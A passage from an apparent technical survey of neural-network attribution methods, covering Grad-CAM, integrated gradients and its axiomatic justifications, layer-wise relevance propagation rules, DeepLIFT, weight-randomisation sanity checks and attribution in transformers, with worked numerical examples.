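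Smilkov and colleagues observe that when black is stored as zero, multiplying the gradient by the input means a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map, even if the network recognised the ball. Multiplication also makes the maps look sharper, but an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map where the gradients have none. A more direct way to check whether a map reflects the model is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

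### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of a convolutional network, the standard type of image network at the time. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. In the last convolutional layer the patterns may be parts of objects, and the grids still preserve rough locations. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aᵏ a weight equal to the average gradient of the class score over its positions,

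αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(position), summed over all Z positions,

and then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ ).

Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input with the feature maps as the input, except that it multiplies each map by a single gradient, averaged over all positions. Averaging evens out some of the variation in the gradients. An earlier method, CAM, took the weight for each map directly from the network, but it required a particular architecture. Grad-CAM gives the same result on those networks and also works on others without retraining.

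The maps are coarse because they are computed from coarse feature maps. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. Enlarging the grid makes it look smooth but adds no detail. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, but it can't show whether the network used the cat's stripes. To recover such details, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by one from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

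Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object in 56.5 per cent of test images, compared with 61.1 per cent for boxes from plain gradients on the same network. This error rate measures whether the map finds the object, but the network may have relied on something else. Grad-CAM's final ReLU also removes evidence against the class. Saturation affects Grad-CAM too. If the two features of the capped sum were cells in a single feature map, that map's weight at (1, 0.5) would be zero and the Grad-CAM map would be blank.

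### Stability under small changes

If gradients jump between neighbouring inputs, someone can search for those jumps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a tiny change to an image that alters its attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. One version of the search lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest, and another moves the centre of the highlighted area. They found images that look identical to a person and receive the same label but have very different attribution maps. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. A doctor who used such a map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong site.

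It is less clear that the attribution method is at fault. The capped sum has different slopes at (0.49, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.5), and a method that reported the same slope for both would be wrong about one of them. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) want attributions to stay the same under small changes that don't change the decision, but to change substantially when an attack alters it.

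Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that common robustness measures penalise legitimate changes. These measures treat two inputs as similar if they are close in pixel values or look alike, and largely ignore differences in the model's output. If the class score has moved, the attribution should be free to move too, even if the label is unchanged. Otherwise the method takes the blame for a weakness of the network. Their own measure is the average distance between the attribution of x and those of inputs x̃ that satisfy

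|f(x) − f(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

so that both the scores and the inputs are close. A generative network, trained afresh for each image, produces the similar inputs. On their three image datasets, this measure ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained models, while the older measures changed the order.

The objection to the older measures is sound, but the replacement only partly addresses it. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set δ high in their experiments, so the score can vary considerably. Even a small δ would not be enough for gradients, because the two points on the capped sum differ by only 0.01 in output but have entirely different slopes.

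Stability does not imply faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust and had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing random sets of features and checking whether the fall in output matched the sum of those features' scores. Part of the gap in fidelity probably comes from this test, because replacing whole features favors methods that estimate contributions over methods like SmoothGrad that estimate slopes.

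## Integrated gradients, between sensitivity and decomposition

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there from the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along this line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes.

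Surveys usually classify integrated gradients as a gradient method because it needs only gradients from the model. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) groups it with gradient times input, which uses the slope only at the input. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a path from the baseline x′ to the input x, so its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) and divide up the output as a decomposition does.

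### The algorithm

A computer approximates the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a reference x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) and compute the gradient of f there.
3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m.

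Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000.

On the capped sum, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) consists of the points (t, 0.5t). The evidence at each point is 1.5t, which reaches the cap at t = 2/3. Both slopes are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so both average 2/3. Multiplying by the distances 1 and 0.5 gives (2/3, 1/3), which sums to 1. With m = 10, six of the ten gradients are (1, 1), so the scores are (0.6, 0.3). We can detect the error because they sum to 0.9 instead of 1. With m = 100, the scores are (0.66, 0.33).

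Averaging also reduces the jumps seen in plain gradients. When the input crosses the cap, from (0.49, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.5), the integrated gradients attributions change only from (0.49, 0.5) to about (0.505, 0.495).

### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness takes three lines. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + t(x − x′) ).

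Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which equals f(x) − f(x′).

The original paper assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak to guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, which include common networks, provided that f has a gradient at almost every point of the path.

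That last condition can fail for max(x1, x2), which is not differentiable anywhere on the diagonal x1 = x2. Integrated gradients is therefore undefined at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0). Close to the diagonal it is defined but unstable, with scores of (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1).

Completeness lets an analyst add scores and read the totals as shares. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46 per cent of one prediction, and all other pairs −3 per cent. On a related network, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The identical scores led them to find a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs.

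### The case for a straight path

The same proof works for any smooth path from the reference to the input, so completeness can't tell us which path to take. If we raise the first feature of the capped sum to 1 and then the second to 0.5, the scores are (1, 0). In the opposite order they are (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path in two stages. They began with four axioms, each of which excludes some rival methods:

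- Implementation invariance excludes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, whose scores can depend on how a network builds its function.
- Completeness excludes plain gradients and occlusion.
- Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their scores. It excludes squared gradients, which quadruple when the output doubles.
- The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores. It excludes RISE, which gives such features the average output.

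They claimed that only path methods satisfy all four, citing a 2004 theorem by Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. The second stage added symmetry, which they claimed only the straight path guarantees. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes f and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference.

Both stages had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. Neither condition holds for neural networks in general. Without these restrictions, a path that doubles back also satisfies the four axioms. For example, for f = x1 · x2 at (1, 0) with reference (0, 0), the path through (0, 1) and then (1, 1) gives scores of (1, −1), although raising a feature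 never lowers f and the second feature ends where it began.

The proposed remedy is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the reference towards the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly those that integrate gradients along a path on which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such methods.

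Shapley values average attributions over all the paths that change one feature at a time. They also satisfy symmetry, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged, so their uniqueness claim for integrated gradients covers only methods that use a single path. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it determines the minimum along the whole path, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

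Even for single paths, symmetry does not guarantee a straight path. Lerma and Lucas observe that symmetry applies only when the two features have equal values at both the baseline and the input, and they construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. For the capped sum at (1, 0.5), the features are unequal, so symmetry does not constrain the path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap with affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusting the model to match must not change the scores. Symmetry makes all features rise together from (0, ..., 0) to (1, ..., 1), so the path between these points is the straight diagonal. Changes of scale then turn this diagonal into the straight line between any other reference and input.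 Integrated gradients is therefore the only method that satisfies both axioms among those that follow one path without reversing.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also drop the restriction to single paths, but they need stronger axioms. One is proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when f depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Together with completeness, this determines the scores for the capped sum, because dividing 1 in the proportion 1 to 0.5 gives (2/3, 1/3). In general, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

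Proportionality is natural when investors put money into a common fund, because dollars are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less natural for a model's features, and someone who doubts the result for the capped sum is unlikely to accept an axiom that requires it. Another of their characterisations starts from products of powers. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 at (2, 2) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the output because it enters the product 100 times, whereas Shapley values split the output equally. They consider the equal split naive but doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

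### How much rests on the reference

None of these axioms determines the reference. For example, take f = x1 · x2 at (1, 1), where the slope for each feature is the value of the other. From (0, 0), both slopes rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). From (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change and the slope for the second is 1 throughout, so the scores are (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases, but with (0, 0) we measure how the two features produced the output together, while with (1, 0) we take the first feature as given and measure what the second added.

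When the whole path from the reference to the input lies in a flat region, integrated gradients gives every feature a score of zero. These scores are correct because the output is the same at both ends, as it is for the capped sum with reference (0.5, 0.5), so there is no difference to explain. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) treats the zero scores as a failure of integrated gradients, but the better remedy is to choose a different reference.

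Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and the attribution would then contain artefacts of that picture. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. Random noise would also lack signal, but a black image can give cleaner pictures of edges.

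Every black pixel scores zero when the reference is black, as it does with gradient times input. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem for a network that recognises a blackbird by its colour. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets in which integrated gradients marks the jets as unimportant, although they are what the network classified. One partial remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white reference.

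Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, averages over references x′ drawn from the training data:

aᵢ = E over x′ of [ integrated gradients for feature i, from x′ to x ].

The scores now sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references. If the output for "dog" is 0.9 for this photograph and averages 0.2 over the training images, the scores sum to 0.7. They explain why the output is higher than for a typical image, whereas scores computed with a black reference explain why it is higher than for a black image. For x1 · x2 at (1, 1), weighting the references (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally gives scores of (1/4, 3/4).

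Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Language models represent each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and the analyst scores each number and adds up the scores for the token. Sundararajan and colleagues set the reference embeddings to zero. No word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a complete lack of importance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the padding token that fills unused positions, the mask token that hides words during training, and the mean of all embeddings. These references compare the text with an empty text, a text whose words are hidden, and a row of average tokens, respectively.

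Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output for texts containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. For texts of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding, so masks came much closer to the recommended zero. For texts of one token, neither output was close to zero (1.36 and 1.40). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger case for using the mask token as the reference in a diffusion language model, which learns to treat masks as missing information because it is trained to fill them in at every position. Most chatbots are autoregressive models, which generate one token after another and have no such trained reference.

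Another variant, sequential integrated gradients, gives each word its own reference, in which only that word is masked. By completeness, the word's score is the output on the full text minus the output with the word masked. This is the occlusion score, so it has the same difficulties with redundant words.

### Other paths

Intermediate points on a straight path can be unlike anything in the training data, and steep regions on the path can add noise to the attributions. According to *FRInGe* (2026), guided integrated gradients reduces this noise by first changing the features with small gradients, while blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. The guided path depends on the model, so linearity no longer holds in general.

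Salek and Enguehard also let the model shape the path, choosing one that avoids steep regions as far as possible. They defend this choice with an axiom that the absolute values of the scores must sum to |f(x) − f(x′)|, which means scores cannot cancel. Their method did better than integrated gradients when they masked the top-ranked pixels of photographs. But the axiom is too strong, because evidence for and against a prediction often does cancel. For f = x1 − x2 at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), both scores would have to be zero, whereas every path gives (1, −1), the obvious answer for a linear model.

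For language models, Sinha Roy and Kundu use real words to build the path. They mark evenly spaced points on the straight line from the mask embedding to the word's embedding, replace each with the embedding of a nearby word, and adjust the result so that no coordinate reverses direction. When they masked the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores in film-review sentences, the prediction of DistilBERT, a small language model, fell by 0.389 on average, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients and 0.301 for an earlier method that also used real words. On the larger BERT, the new and earlier methods tied at 0.293. Some of the improvement may come from using the mask embedding as the reference, since the earlier method used padding. The new method's scores also missed the total required by completeness by a median of about 25 per cent, far more than the 5 per cent Sundararajan and colleagues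 aimed for.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. *GrAInS* (2025) compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on language and vision-language models and found integrated gradients the most reliable. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports poor results for a version that scales all the embeddings up from zero together. This version gave early tokens too much weight and obscured "Columbia", the word that determined the meaning in the paper's example. Near zero, the embeddings were unlike any real text and the gradients were large, so this part of the path dominated the average. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking tokens, and the method's overall faithfulness score was 61.61 in one setting and 11.12 in another.

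## Decomposition, or passing the score back through the network

Decomposition methods divide up the output by going backward through the computation that produced it, one layer at a time, whereas integrated gradients does so by collecting slopes at many points between the reference and the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known decomposition method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for image classifiers. A unit's relevance is the share of the output it holds during the backward pass, and the relevance that reaches the input features is the attribution.

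### Layer-wise relevance propagation, step by step

In a standard network, unit k multiplies the activation aⱼ of each unit below it by a weight wⱼₖ, adds up the products and a bias bₖ, and passes the total

zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

through a ReLU. LRP then works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the output unit to f(x).
3. Divide the relevance Rₖ of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to zₖ.
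4. Add up what each unit receives from all the units it feeds, then repeat step 3 one layer further down until the relevance reaches the input.

Steps 3 and 4 together make up the basic rule, LRP-0:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

Take a network with two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output h1 + 2·h2. At (1, 2), h1 = 4 and h2 = 1, so the output is 6. Passing this output back as relevance gives 4 to h1 and 2 to h2. Each unit's relevance is then split in proportion to what the features contributed to it. Both features contributed 2 to h1, so each receives 2. The first feature contributed −1 to h2 and the second contributed 2, so they receive −2 and 4. The final attribution is (0, 6), with 0 for the first feature because its positive relevance from h1 cancels its negative relevance from h2.

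The relevance in each layer sums to 6, a property called conservation. Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since whatever flows into a unit must flow out again. Conservation from layer to layer gives completeness relative to an output of zero, unless the network has biases. Biases receive part of the relevance, and that part isn't assigned to any feature, so the feature scores may add up to more or less than the output.

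Conservation alone does not make an attribution sensible. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to a linear model's output of 2. Bach and colleagues consider a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute contributions, which would give scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to 2, but the second feature lowered the output and still gets a positive score. The basic rule gives 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and later work has produced a family of rules.

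### The epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 10 and −9.9, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. The epsilon rule, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε) · Rₖ.

With ε = 0.1, the shares in this example fall to 50 and −49.5, and half of the relevance disappears. In general, the rule removes relevance from units whose inputs are weak or contradictory, so relevance is only approximately conserved.

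The gamma rule, LRP-γ, favours positive contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) ] · Rₖ,

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum in the denominator includes the bias, treated as the weight from a unit whose activation is always 1. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows, the negative contributions count for less and less, until the relevance goes only to units that contributed positively. Many papers list this limit as a rule of its own, under the name z⁺ or α1β0.

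Applying the rules to the two hidden units of the small network above gives the following scores. We set ε far larger than usual to make its effect visible.

| Rule | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 6 |
| LRP-γ, very large γ | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Practitioners usually combine several rules in one network. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image network, because it closely follows the gradient and so is affected by the noise of shattered gradients in deeper stacks of layers. They found that LRP-ε works well in the fully connected layers near the output and in the topmost convolutional layers. For the other convolutional layers they prefer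 a rule that favours positive contributions, because one can rarely identify each pixel's separate positive or negative effect after so many nonlinear layers, and it is more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels as a whole.

The input layer needs a rule of its own, because pixel values do not behave like activations. Under the rules above, black pixels always score zero, as they do with gradient times input. The zᴮ rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h, and replaces the contribution xw with

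xw − lw⁺ − hw⁻,

where w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. With l = 0 and h = 1, a black pixel attached to a weight of −2 now contributes 2, because the unit would have been lower had the pixel been white. This is one of the few remedies for the black-pixel problem that doesn't require a second reference image.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far rest on intuition and on how the maps look. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and others proposed in 2017, is an attempt to derive them. It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point x̃ by a linear one:

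f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃).

If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum are scores that add up to roughly f(x). This works poorly for a whole deep network because the gradient is noisy and the nearest root point is often an adversarial example, an input that looks the same as x to a person but has an output of zero.

Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one unit at a time. It assumes that the relevance of unit k is its activation times a constant, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. A ReLU unit that is switched on is a linear function of its inputs, so the expansion is exact, and the share that goes to unit j is

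(aⱼ − ãⱼ) · wⱼₖ · cₖ,

where ã is the root point for that unit. Choosing ã amounts to choosing the rule.

In the small network, h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, so c = 2. With the root point (0, 0), x1 gets −2 and x2 gets 4, as under the basic rule. With (1, 1), where x2 − x1 is also zero, they get 0 and 2, as under the gamma rule with very large γ. This second root point differs from the input (1, 2) only in x2, the feature that raised the unit's activation. Samek, Arras and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-0 to its root point, the origin, which is so far from the data that irrelevant factors enter the comparison.

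The weak point of the derivation is that it treats cₖ as constant. The relevance that reaches a unit from above depends on the activations of the whole layer below, so cₖ varies with the same activations that the expansion changes. Samek, Arras and colleagues reply that this dependence is diluted because cₖ is built from sums over many units. Their argument supports treating cₖ as approximately constant, but it is less convincing in small networks. The root points can also differ from unit to unit, so the finished attribution may not be a comparison of x with any single input. Deep Taylor decomposition usefully makes the assumption behind each rule explicit, but someone still has to decide which root points are reasonable.

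### DeepLIFT and the capped sum

Without a reference, LRP has trouble with saturation. The capped sum, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), has one hidden unit, whose activation is 0 at (1, 0.5). The output of 1 therefore comes entirely from the output unit's bias. The basic rule gives all the relevance to the bias and none to the hidden unit, so the attribution to the features is (0, 0). The gamma rule doesn't change this because the hidden unit's activation is zero.

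DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, divides up the difference between the output at the input and at a reference. It runs the network on both and records the change Δ in every unit. In a weighted sum, each input's share of the change is its weight times its own change. Biases are the same in both runs, so they drop out. For a nonlinear unit, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the change after the nonlinearity to the change before it,

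m = Δ(output of the unit) / Δ(input of the unit),

in place of the slope, and multiplies these ratios backward through the layers as backpropagation multiplies slopes.

With the reference (0, 0), the quantity 1 − x1 − x2 falls by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5. The first feature contributes −1 to this change and the second contributes −0.5. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of its output change to its input change is −1 / −1.5 = 2/3. Multiplying each contribution by this ratio gives −2/3 and −1/3. The network's output subtracts the hidden unit, so the scores are (2/3, 1/3), which sum to 1. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, but DeepLIFT needed only two forward runs and no points in between.

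The two methods also share a weakness. The function min(x1, x2) can be written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The hidden unit outputs zero at both the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), so the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the first feature. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. Here x1 raises the hidden unit's input by 1 and −x2 lowers it by 3. RevealCancel averages the effect each change has on the unit's output when applied before the other and when applied after it, which gives 0.5 and −0.5. The feature scores become (0.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values.

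### Two networks, one function

A decomposition follows the network's structure, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. For non-negative inputs, the capped sum is also equal to

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

At (1, 0.5), the first hidden unit is 1.5 and the second is 0.5. Under the gamma rule with very large γ, the output passes all its relevance to the first unit, the only one with a positive contribution. That unit divides the relevance in proportion to x1 and x2, which gives an attribution of (2/3, 1/3), compared with (0, 0) for the first network. Even γ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.3). The basic rule gives (0, 0) for both networks, because in the second network the relevance passed to the features through the two hidden units cancels.

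DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (2/3, 1/3) for both versions of the capped sum, but it can give different attributions for other networks that compute the same function. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, this happens because the chain rule holds for slopes but not for ratios of finite changes. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) are equal everywhere, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second.

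Defenders of these methods reply that an explanation can legitimately depend on how the network computes. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes rule-based methods as explaining a prediction through messages passed between units, which by design depend on the network's structure. On this view, both results for the capped sum are correct. The first network starts from full suspicion and subtracts any remaining trust, which is zero at (1, 0.5). The second adds the suspicion from the two phrases and subtracts the excess. An engineer who wants to know which parts of the network produced the output may want the two explanations to differ.

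The defence is weaker when someone wants to know which phrases made the email look like spam, because the two filters give the same output for any given email. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that the random starting point of training may determine which one it learns. The attribution would then depend on that starting point.

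*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests attribution methods on grids of images, with each classification head connected to only one image so that the others can't influence its output. One experiment adds two units that collect the activations from the disconnected images with opposite signs and cancel in the next layer. The function is unchanged, but the z⁺ rule ignores the negative unit and passes relevance through the positive one. In VGG19, an image classifier, this moved nearly all the attribution to the disconnected images.

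The same trick works on a function as simple as f = x1. For non-negative inputs we can write it as

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(100·x2) − ReLU(100·x2).

At (1, 1), the z⁺ rule assigns 1/101 to the first feature and 100/101 to the second, although the second has no influence on the output. These scores could still be described as reflecting the mechanism, since the network does compute with x2, but they omit the half that cancels the other. The basic rule keeps both halves and assigns 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second.

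Nobody trains networks with such units on purpose, but a milder problem can arise in the many image networks that follow a convolution with batch normalisation, a layer that only rescales and shifts its input at prediction time. Merging the two layers leaves the function unchanged but can change the LRP scores. According to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, restructuring the network into a standard form in this way, called canonization, can overcome the problem. Canonization removes differences that arise from splitting one linear operation into two. It gives no basis for choosing between the two versions of the capped sum, because both are already plain sequences of weighted sums and ReLUs.

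### Randomising the weights

The main criticism of backward rules is that their maps may hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. In the main version, they started at the output layer and randomised one more layer at each step, comparing each new map with the original by rank correlation and a measure of visual similarity. Once the upper layers are random, the network no longer distinguishes the classes, so a map that explains its prediction should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the lower layers.

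Their experiments did not cover LRP with the rules that favor positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues, in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), extended the test to LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and five other methods that modify the backward pass. All except DeepLIFT failed.

They also offered a mathematical reason. In Deng and colleagues' formulation, a backward pass multiplies the output by one matrix per layer. Each entry is the fraction of an upper unit's relevance that goes to a lower unit, and under the z⁺ rule no entry is negative. Multiplying many such matrices tends to produce a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all proportional to each other. Apart from its overall size, the relevance pattern at the bottom is then nearly the same whatever the upper layers passed down.

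Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 per cent to the other unit. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and the one for "dog" starts with it all on the second, (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and the two maps look the same. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passes 200 per cent directly down and −100 per cent to the other unit, relevance is still conserved, but after three layers "cat" has (14, −13) and "dog" has (−13, 14). The two explanations stay distinct, but they now contain large scores that nearly cancel, which is the kind of noise the positive-leaning rules were meant to suppress.

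Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test comparing maps from trained and random networks. If the object is the most conspicuous thing in the picture, both networks may give maps that highlight it, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the original conclusions may be due more to the tasks than to the methods.

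Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so the units that responded strongly to the image still do, and they are likely to contribute strongly to the output of whatever random layers come above them. A faithful map should therefore change only to a limited extent. Maps made of unrelated pixel values pass the test easily, even though they are uninformative. Binder, Weber and colleagues also found that the test ranks methods differently from measures of how well a map predicts changes in the output.

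These replies are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, since that ranking favors noisy methods. They do not answer the convergence argument, which follows from the rule itself and needs no random weights or similarity measure. That argument applies most directly to methods that pass back only positive relevance, such as the z⁺ rule used throughout a deep network and the version of deep Taylor decomposition that gives the same rule. It does not apply to LRP-0 or DeepLIFT, whose shares can be negative. Using LRP-ε near the output and LRP-γ below it is an intermediate case. The upper layers can still separate the classes, and a convolution passes relevance only to nearby positions, so the lower layers can preserve roughly where the upper layers placed the relevance, even if they lose the fine detail.

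### What transformers required

The rules above assume weighted sums with fixed weights. Two operations in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, don't meet this assumption. In an attention layer, each token's new representation is a weighted average of vectors called values, one per token. The weights depend on the input, because the layer computes them by comparing vectors called queries and keys, then applying a softmax so that the weights sum to 1. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's representation and divides by its standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that these dependencies break conservation.

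Gradient times input does not preserve the total score through attention or normalisation. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1), each factor scores 1, so the scores sum to 2 although the output is 1. Normalisation makes the sum too small. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first coordinate of 0.6. The two inputs score 0.384 and −0.384 for that coordinate, which sum to zero because changing the vector's length does not change the result. In a deep transformer, relevance would grow in some layers and vanish in others.

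One remedy, which Ali and colleagues called conservative propagation in 2022, treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics from the forward pass as constants. Attention and normalisation then become weighted sums with fixed weights. In the example, fixing the length at 5 gives the first coordinate the full 0.6. DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers by Wróbel and colleagues, follows the same principle. However, relevance then flows only through the values. If a question makes a model attend to one sentence of a document, the words of that sentence can receive credit for what they contributed, but the question receives none for directing attention to it.

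The rules that Achtibat and colleagues proposed in *AttnLRP* (2024) also send relevance through the attention weights. When an output is a product, each factor gets half of the relevance. The rule for the softmax comes from a Taylor expansion:

Rᵢ = zᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′),

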